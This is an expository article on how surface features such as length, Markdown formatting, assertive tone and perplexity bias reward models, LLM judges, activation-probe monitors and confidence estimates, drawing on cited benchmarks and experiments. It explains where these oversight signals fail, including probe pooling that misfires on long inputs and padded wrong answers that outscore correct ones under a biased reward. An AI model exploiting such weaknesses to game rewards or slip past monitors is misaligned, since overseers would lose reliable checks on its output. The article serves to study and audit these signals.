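# How Length, Formatting, Tone and Fluency Bias Reward Models, LLM Judges, Activation Probes and Confidence Estimates

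## What the four signals measure and what a surface confound is

Large language models write far more text than people can check, so developers rely on automatic scores. An oversight signal is any automatic score developers use to judge a model's output or internal state. Four kinds are common. A reward model is trained on human comparisons of responses and gives each response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A confidence estimate is a score for how likely an answer is to be right.

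All four signals are based on text or on a model's processing of text. The length, formatting, tone and fluency of a text are surface features, meaning they can change while the content stays the same. When a surface feature is correlated with quality in the data, a signal can look accurate by tracking the feature instead of the quality. Statisticians call such a feature a confound.

An arithmetic question makes this concrete. A train ticket costs £14 and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay? The total is £49. Suppose a model produces three answers:

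- The short correct answer takes 20 words: £28 for the adults, £21 for the children, £49 together.
- The long correct answer does the same sum in 120 words. It restates the question, explains half price and checks the total.
- The long wrong answer has the same length and layout, but puts the children's fares at £24 and arrives at £52.

### From a response to a number

A reward model starts from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links their picks to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

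P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.5. A one-point lead raises it to 0.73 and a two-point lead to 0.88. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build such a model. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) into a single score. Training then minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where x is the prompt, y_c is the response people chose and y_r is the one they rejected. This pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's.

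The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so adding 100 points to every answer to the train question changes none of the probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). The comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If an answer about train fares gets a reward of 3.1 and a poem gets 1.4, that doesn't mean the fares answer is better. In an audit, a plot of raw reward against length across many prompts partly shows these arbitrary offsets between prompts.

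Developers use reward models as the target in training, as a way to choose among several responses, and sometimes to evaluate finished models.

An LLM judge needs only a prompt and no training of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one response. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps with questions like the one about train fares.

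Grading ten responses takes ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45, but grades are coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values, so roughly two thirds of pairs of similar responses tied. On 7,000 pairs that the same model judged both ways, pairwise comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. The improvement was less dependable when the task was to choose among four responses.

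LLM judges were first used in place of human raters for evaluation, and are now also used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) turns pairwise verdicts into a reward by taking each response's average win rate against the other responses in its group. This took about six times as long as training with a judge that grades each response.

Activation probes look inside the model. At each layer, and for each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. A linear probe multiplies that list, h, by a list of learned weights, w, and adds a constant b:

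s = w·h + b.

With a toy activation of (1.5, 0.5), weights of (2, −1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to 0.82. Training finds the weights from labelled examples. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) takes a shortcut and sets w to the average activation of attempts that passed minus the average activation of attempts that failed.

A monitor has to pool the scores of a response's tokens into one score, and this pooling can tie a probe to length even when nothing in w does. Say the tokens of a short answer score 0, 0, 4 and 0. The mean is 1, the maximum is 4 and the last-token score is 0. Adding four tokens of harmless padding that each score 0 lowers the mean to 0.5 and leaves the maximum at 4. But the maximum is also sensitive to length, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a thousand crossed the alarm threshold,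 independently of the rest, a 100-token response would trigger a false alarm about 10% of the time and a 1,000-token response 63% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but the false alarm rate would still rise with length.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared these options with several others, including attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights are learned in training. For spotting conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, attention pooling and the plain mean were among the best, and the last-token score was consistently poor. No option is best in every setting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that attention pooling raised too many alarms on long inputs, and got better results by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens.

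Developers mainly use probes to monitor models. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost no compute. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the developer can block the request or send it to a slower check that uses more compute. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini to catch attempted misuse.

There are four main types of confidence estimate. One uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Another samples the same question repeatedly and measures agreement, so 16 matching answers out of 20 would give 0.8. A third trains a classifier on answers known to be right or wrong, often using the model's activations. The last asks the model how sure it is. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement between samples was the most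 reliable of the methods that need no training, and that training on correctness labels generally worked better. A system can use the estimate to decide whether to answer, abstain or look something up.

The four kinds of signal overlap. A confidence classifier that works on activations is effectively a probe, and a reward model is a linear layer on a language model's last activation.

### AUROC and best-of-N

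Studies of these signals often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

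Now suppose the correct answers have 20, 30 and 60 words and the wrong ones 50 and 90. Ranking them only by length, shortest first, gives the same order as before and the same AUROC of 0.83. AUROC alone therefore can't distinguish the confidence estimate from a word count. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that an automatic rule usually decides which answers count as correct, and that this rule can have its own length bias.

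AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, but a deployed monitor uses only one. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to one prompt, scores them with a signal and keeps the one with the highest score. If a model gets the train question right 30% of the time, four draws include at least one correct answer 76% of the time, and sixteen draws almost always do. But the user only benefits if the signal gives a correct answer the highest score. Landesberg gives an example with four responses of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector returns the 0.90 response. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the average quality is about 0.74. If the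 0.68 response is the longest, a selector that picks by length returns it, which is worse than choosing at random.

A judge can have this problem even when its overall agreement with reference scores is respectable. Across 5,000 prompts, Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Using the judge to choose the best of four responses captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, and agreement on those differences doesn't help choose among responses to the same prompt.

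A larger N does not necessarily improve best-of-N sampling. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If the scores of incorrect responses spread widely enough, drawing more samples eventually makes the selected answer worse.

### What an unbiased signal would do

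For the three answers about train fares, a confidence estimate free of length bias would be equally high for the two correct answers and low for the wrong one. A judge comparing correctness would rate the two correct answers equal and both better than the wrong one. A deception probe should give all three a low score, because an honest arithmetic mistake is not a lie.

The reward model is less clear-cut, because its target is human preference, and many people would rather read 20 words than 120. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a sensible standard, which is that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed. A reward model that meets this standard picks the correct answer over a wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose. Reward may still be related to length across answers that differ in correctness.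 The paper's test uses sets of three answers much like those above, except that its wrong answers are about as short as the concise correct ones. A long wrong answer is a harder test for a signal that favours length, because the signal's bias then favours the wrong answer over the concise correct one.

The table uses invented scores to show how bias enters. A correct answer earns two points and a wrong one earns none, with a bonus added for length. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula.

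| Length bonus | Short correct | Long correct | Long wrong | Probability that short correct beats long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.88 |
| 1 point per 100 words | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| 3 points per 100 words | 2.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 0.27 |

### Three faults that share the name "length bias"

People use "length bias" for at least three different things, and each needs different evidence.

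**Correlation with length.** Even the signal with no bonus can show this. Take ten long answers of which eight are correct, and ten short answers of which four are. The long ones average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.8, though the signal ignores length completely. The gap belongs to the dataset. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method:

E[R | long] − E[R | short].

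They contrast it with the effect of changing the one attribute while holding everything else about the response fixed:

E[R(long version) − R(short version)].

When they estimated both for several leading reward models, the naive estimates for length were much larger. They suggest that the familiar length bias of reward models may be mostly an artefact of the naive comparison. This strong claim depends on how well anyone can produce two versions that differ only in length. Even if the claim is too strong, correlation alone is weak evidence of a fault.

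**Sensitivity to length.** A signal is sensitive to length if its score changes when only the length changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls the absence of such a change causal invariance. The score changes between the two correct answers in the lower rows of the table, but the longer one also checks its total, and a judge of teaching quality might fairly give credit for that. A tester therefore has to say which property the signal is meant to measure before calling its sensitivity an error.

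An **error because of length** occurs when the signal ranks a wrong answer above a correct one and would not have done so had their lengths been equal. This happens only in the bottom row, where the long wrong answer scores a full point higher than the short correct one. A signal that penalises length can also make this kind of error, by ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. In a monitor, the equivalent is flagging a harmless response because it is long.

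The older term "verbosity bias", which Zheng and colleagues define as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear or accurate, covers both sensitivity and error. Sensitivity becomes error when the effect of length is large enough to put a worse answer first. At one point per 100 words, the signal is sensitive to length but still ranks all three answers acceptably, so an audit of those three would find no wrong choice. But 200 extra words are enough to offset the two points for correctness. A wrong answer of more than 220 words would therefore beat the short correct one, and training a model against this signal would reward it for writing such answers.

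## Choosing the features to test, and why the signals share them

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports how a reward model called FsfairX scored two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The first is short and correct. The second runs to several paragraphs, opens with "Sure!", puts key phrases in bold and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the second answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. Because the answers differ in length, bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks all at once, a developer can't tell from this comparison which of these is responsible. An audit therefore needs to list the features and measure each one separately.

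| Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters or tokens |
| Bold text | Number of Markdown bold marks |
| Lists | Whether the response has a list, or the number of items |
| Paragraphs | Number of blank lines between blocks of text |
| Hedging | Phrases such as "might" or "I'm not sure" per 100 words |
| Assertiveness | Human rating from 1 to 5 |
| Warmth | Human rating from 1 to 5, or a sentiment classifier's score |
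| Fluency | Perplexity under a named language model |

Length and formatting are easy to measure. Shinoda and colleagues measure length in characters, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses tokens for length and a yes-or-no flag for lists. Language models split text into tokens differently, so characters are the safer unit for comparing signals built on different models. The flag is crude because it treats a response with one bullet point the same as a response with twenty.

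Tone has no agreed formula. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines assertiveness bias as a preference for confident answers over hedged ones, and sentiment bias as a difference in judgement caused by emotional tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had a separate group of crowdworkers rate each answer's assertiveness from 1 to 5. They also used a sentiment classifier trained on Twitter posts as a rough proxy. Counting phrases is easier than collecting ratings, but a careless count will mistake the month "May" for the hedge "may".

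Fluency usually means correct grammar and spelling, which hardly vary in modern model output: Hosking and colleagues found such errors in under 1% of responses. Likelihood varies much more. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a response y of n tokens to a prompt x is

PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Perplexity depends on the model, so the same paragraph can have low perplexity under one model and high perplexity under another.

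These features are hard to vary one at a time. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer in a cautious, uncertain way, the answers also tended to be shorter, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Anyone who rewrites a response to change one feature should then remeasure all the others. Some correlation between features is acceptable, because the formal framework in Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), *Reward Bias Substitution*, requires only that no feature on the list be redundant given the rest.

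### When a feature carries information

A feature on the list is not automatically a fault. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature φᵢ spurious if the expected true quality R of a response,

E[R | x, all the other features],

stays the same whatever value φᵢ takes. If knowing the feature would still improve a guess about quality, they call it structurally relevant. The definition depends on the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used for testing. Length could be spurious for sums about train fares and relevant for legal memos. They also note that a partly informative feature such as length may land on the relevant side, and that preference data alone can't fully establish which features really contribute to quality.

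This is why an audit shouldn't aim for zero correlation with length. In the earlier example of ten long and ten short answers, a signal unaffected by length still gave the long ones 0.8 points more on average, because more of them were correct. To force the correlation to zero, a developer would have to subtract 0.8 from every long answer's score. A long correct answer would then score 1.2 and a short correct one 2.0, which is a new bias against long answers. Fein and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the score not change with length when correctness is held fixed.

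Many tasks have no correctness label, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the signal with people's choices. If people choose the longer version of an answer 40% of the time, a reward model should too. This is a reasonable target for a model of human preference, but it includes whatever biases those people have.

Holding quality fixed also separates bias from incompetence. If a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't spot the mistake, correcting for length won't help. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgement error. They define a judgement bias as a systematic change in the verdict when only task-irrelevant attributes or context change, so they measure bias only on comparisons that the judge originally got right.

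A longer answer may simply contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, build this into a decomposition of quality as an evaluator e sees it:

Qₑ(z | x) ∝ Dₑ(z | x) + Hₑ(z | x).

Here z is the response. D is desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity and doesn't depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length. On this account, evaluators favour long answers mainly because they contain more information.

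They tested desirability and information separately, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. To vary desirability, they held information roughly constant and asked for biased, illogical or toxic answers, among others. These lost to GPT-4's ordinary answers well over half the time. To vary information, they asked for concise or detailed answers. The detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least. The simplest test, and the most useful for an audit, was to paste the same answer three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information. The repeated answer won less than half the time against the original, so GPT-4 was evidently not judging by length alone.

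Pasting is an extreme case, though, because any reader would find it odd, while ordinary padding looks like new material. In one of the paper's examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words over a shorter one that people preferred. Conditional entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether anyone wanted it. The decomposition is best treated as a reminder that a longer answer can add useful content, unwanted content or words that add no content, and it doesn't establish that a judge's preference for length is harmless.

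### Human raters

Reward models learn from human comparisons, so a bias in the signal may come from the raters. Early evidence showed a mild preference for longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions, and 59.6% in a Stack Exchange dataset that used upvotes.

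Reward models trained on these data favored longer answers much more strongly than the data did. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT and 0.55 for Stack Exchange. During training, the models stayed unsure about most pairs and became confident mainly about pairs where the longer answer had won, which may explain how a small imbalance in the data grew. When the models were confident but wrong, they had usually preferred the longer answer.

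If the imbalance in the data causes the correlation, removing the imbalance should weaken it. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack Exchange, the correlation fell to −0.09, and the reward model still picked the preferred answer 61.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the preference data caused the correlation on Stack Exchange. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it may have vanished only because the model learned very little.

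For tone, Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and rated quality. This could mean that people like assertive answers or that good answers tend to be assertive. Another experiment helps distinguish the two. They instructed models to write in an authoritative or a cautious style, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a subset of answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are imperfect, but they would have had to make many mistakes, unevenly split between the styles, to produce this pattern.

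Experts may also favour longer answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The lawyers preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time, but the higher-level work was usually longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker document in each pair to reverse which was longer, and returning lawyers made 300 more comparisons. The researchers estimated that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length.

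This estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it. If the excellent document wins 70% of the time when it is longer, length would account for about 13 of the 20 percentage points above chance, and the document would win only about 44% of the time when shorter. That effect is large, but it isn't necessarily a bias. A longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a client needs to know about, and regenerating the weaker document at greater length may have improved it. Yang and colleagues raise the same caveat.

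There is direct evidence that people's ratings vary with length and assertiveness, and evidence that assertiveness also makes them less accurate. But human preference doesn't account for all of the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork collection, which developers widely use to train reward models. When only one response had a list or similar structure, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They then wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, covering length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the choices of a reward model trained on Skywork.

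They interpret this as amplification of small skews in the training data. That explanation fits structure and jargon, which the training labels favoured, but amplification alone doesn't explain why the two averages have opposite signs. The rewritten responses exaggerate each feature, and people may dislike the exaggeration more than a reward model penalises it. Or some of the model's preference may not come from the labels.

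### Labels made by other models

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a model to label data instead. An LLM judge may pick the better response for a reward model's training data, or label conversations as honest or deceptive to train a probe. The reward model or probe then also learns any preference the judge has for surface features.

A few judge errors can make length predict the deception label, even when length and honesty are unrelated. Suppose a dataset has 400 short and 400 long answers, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive ones in each group. The judge labels all of them correctly except for 40 short honest answers, which it marks as deceptive because they seem evasive. As a result, 60% of the short answers are labeled deceptive, compared with 50% of the long ones. A probe trained on these labels would gain accuracy on them by treating shortness as a sign of deception,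 even though 95% of the labels are correct.

Shinoda and colleagues provide direct evidence that labels can transmit a length preference, though to a chat model and not to another oversight signal. For about 60,000 prompts, they had a reward model score five responses and took the highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs. When the reward model was FsfairX, the trained model's answers became 20% longer. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from its scores before labelling, the answers became 4% shorter. With a second reward model, answers became 11% longer without the penalty and 20% shorter with it. The prompts and candidate responses were the same throughout, so the difference came from the labels.

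A reward model trained on such pairs would very likely pick up the same preference, because Direct Preference Optimization, the method that trained the chat model, fits the same kind of paired comparisons. The closest direct evidence comes from RLCD, the third dataset that Singhal and colleagues used. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, one of them under an instruction to be unhelpful, and the instruction determined the label. The longer response was preferred in 63.1% of pairs, a bigger imbalance than in either of the other datasets, and the resulting reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with length. Because no judge compared the responses, we can only infer from how the training works that probes trained on a judge's labels would pick up the judge's bias.

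In RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length was still 0.62 after the dataset was balanced for length. Other features of the preferred responses may have acted as proxies for length, or the underlying language model may already have favored longer responses.

### Familiar text

All four signals depend on a language model pretrained to predict text. Pretraining makes some writing more familiar to the model than other writing, before any responses are labelled. If familiarity affects how a signal scores a response, signals trained on unrelated labels could still have the same bias.

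The main evidence comes from judges that favour their own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. They asked eight models to judge pairs that included their own answers, and computed

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one).

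GPT-4 had the highest bias, at 0.520. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Close calls may explain part of this gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, so the remaining 278 probably include many on which even an unbiased judge would often disagree with them.

To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human raters chose a given answer within each group. This was possible for six of the eight models, four of which favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Several Llama models did the same in a follow-up. For most of the six, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference at a given perplexity.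 Every model also assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers. They conclude that judges prefer familiar text, and that their own text is the most familiar to them.

This is plausible, but it leaves a good deal unexplained:

- GPT-4, the most biased judge, was not in the perplexity test, because its developer didn't expose the necessary probabilities. In the examples the researchers examined, its preferences looked more like matters of style. Asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, and then preferred that answer to one that just gave the list.
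- One of the models, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text more than people did and found its own answers more predictable, yet had a slightly negative self-preference score. If familiarity were the whole explanation, that score should have been positive.
- Two weaker models, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, didn't fit the general pattern.
- Nobody changed the perplexity of an answer while keeping everything else the same. Predictable answers may also be longer, tidier or more confident, and the judge could be responding to any of these.

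*Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists work on other explanations for self-preference, including whether judges recognise their own writing and "preference leakage". It tries to reduce self-preference through response style and the data used after pretraining. That data matters because a style could become familiar through later fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The perplexity results can't distinguish the two, since both make text more predictable.

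How far the explanation extends beyond judges varies by signal. A confidence estimate based on token probabilities depends on likelihood by construction. Likelihood is partly informative there, because a model that knows an answer tends to give it a higher probability, but an unusual wording of the same answer gets a lower one. For reward models and probes, the link to pretraining is mostly inferred from their shared foundations, although a reward model that favours a particular model's style, or a probe whose scores track likelihood, would be consistent with it.

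A cleaner test would be to train two reward models on identical labels, starting from language models with different pretraining data. A difference in their biases would point to pretraining, but matching biases would be harder to interpret, because most language models learn from much of the same web text.

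## Testing a reward model

Skewed labels and shared pretraining are reasons to expect bias in a reward model, but an audit has to measure it. For length, that takes responses whose length changes while their correctness stays the same. Fein and colleagues built a set of these from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems written in words:

1. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times.
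2. The researchers checked the answers and sampled one correct and one wrong attempt per problem. The correct ones averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184.
3. The same language model rewrote the correct attempt to be at least two to three times as long, keeping the answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.
4. Each reward model scored all three, and the researchers counted how often each correct version beat the wrong answer.

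The wrong answer is the same in both comparisons, so any difference between the two accuracies comes from the rewriting. Suppose a reward model produces these invented counts on 200 problems:

| | Verbose beats wrong | Verbose loses to wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise beats wrong | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Concise loses to wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Accuracy is 80% with the concise answer and 60% with the verbose one, a gap of −20 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is about 3.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In 50 problems the rewriting made the reward model choose a wrong answer that it had previously rejected, and in 10 it did the opposite. An audit should publish all four cells because the gap shows only the net effect. If those two cells had held 30 problems each, the gap would have been zero even though the rewriting had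 changed 60 verdicts.

The real accuracies, in percent, were:

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, a 2023 reward model from the OpenAssistant project, has the familiar length bias. Its score of 83.7% is not evidence of mathematical ability, because it did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length. A program that only counted words would produce a similar but more extreme pattern.

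The four newer models have the reverse bias, against long answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, could usually tell a correct solution from a wrong one, but its accuracy fell most of the way to chance when the correct solution was padded. A developer who tested only for a preference for long answers would have missed this bias in all four models.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for verbose responses. To make the three Skywork models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) used human checks and LLM annotators to select 26 million preference pairs from 40 million, then trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. That loss doesn't penalise length, so the aversion must come from the data or the underlying language models. The three models were trained the same way but have different gaps, which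 suggests that the underlying model matters. Fein and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without the curation, so overcorrection is a plausible explanation but hasn't been demonstrated.

The rewrites may also contribute to the gaps. A fairly small language model wrote them after being told to add explanation and context, and many readers would like the result less. Some rewrites may also contain new errors. It is therefore defensible to score a padded correct answer lower, but it shouldn't score below a wrong one. In the worst cases, a simple edit to the reward model's activations can also undo most of the gap.

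### Formatting

The GSM8K test has no verbose wrong answer, and it leaves formatting alone. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, cover both. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and a wrong response. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark averages in three groups:

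- **Easy:** the correct response has the richer style.
- **Normal:** the styles match.
- **Hard:** the wrong response has the richer style.

A reward model that responded only to style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. In 2024 the top model on the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, which is below chance.

Some newer models do far better. The table combines the earlier result with scores from two other papers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces the developers' scores for the later Skywork models, and *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a score for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

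| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

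AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised verbosity more than any other model on GSM8K, but in this test it strongly favours the richer style. The bias of the three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested also changes sign between the two tests, though the change is smaller.

RM-Bench creates its concise answers by having GPT-4o summarise detailed ones, which removes content. In the chat prompts, this shortens correct answers from about 350 tokens to 40. Fein and colleagues instead pad a solution that is already complete. A reward model whose scores rise until an answer is complete and fall once it becomes repetitive would produce both results. Markdown may also account for part of the preference on RM-Bench. An auditor who reports a "length bias" should give the range of lengths and say how the longer text was produced.

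The average over prompts hides large differences between subjects. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on an earlier Skywork dataset, and in one run it scored 42.0% on Hard overall, but 17.8% in maths and 96.7% on harmful requests that the correct response refuses. A refusal is clearly different from dangerous instructions, whereas a wrong solution may differ from a correct one in a single line. Style seems to decide the comparison mainly when the reward model has trouble detecting the difference in content, as it did in maths, where it scored only 60.7% even when the styles matched.

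*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of each kind of formatting, which RM-Bench can't do. It took responses containing a feature and paired each with a copy that had only that feature removed. Using 200 pairs per feature, it measured how often the version with the feature scored higher, counting ties as half. A model with no preference for or against the feature would have a win rate of about 50%, give or take 7 points of sampling error.

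FsfairX, the reward model from the autumn-leaves example, scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time, the version with a list 68.5% of the time, and the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, scored the bold version higher 98% of the time but showed almost no preference on lists (50.5%). A reward model can evidently be biased towards one kind of formatting and not another, so a single "formatting" score would hide some of these biases by averaging them.

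These win rates measure how consistent a preference is, not how large it is. If bold text added a hundredth of a point to every score, the bold version would win 100% of pairs of otherwise identical answers, but the bolding would almost never make a worse answer outscore a better one. An audit should also report the average change in reward, alongside the typical gap in reward between a good answer and a bad one.

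A small amount of data can teach a reward model to prefer formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Bold versions still won 57.5% of comparisons and lists 51%. They then added pairs in which the formatted version was preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the win rate rose to 88% for bold and, in a separate run, to 77.5% for lists.

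Shinoda and colleagues used existing comparisons from RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and split them by whether the better response had more or less of a feature. This is cheaper than rewriting, and it covers features such as paragraph breaks. The accuracies were:

| Feature | FsfairX, better response has more | FsfairX, better response has less | 70B model, more | 70B model, less |
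|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1 | 77.9 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Paragraph breaks | 93.2 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8 | 71.1 | 97.9 | 90.7 |

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B has almost no length gap on RewardBench, but it scored only 52.4% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, against 92.8% on Easy. A small gap on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of style bias. RewardBench may contain larger differences in quality than RM-Bench.

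The results for exclamation marks show why this method needs caution. In this table, FsfairX appears to favor them, but in Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs it usually preferred the version without them. These results can both be true, because the split shows only a correlation with exclamation marks, while the edited pairs show how the model responds to the marks themselves.

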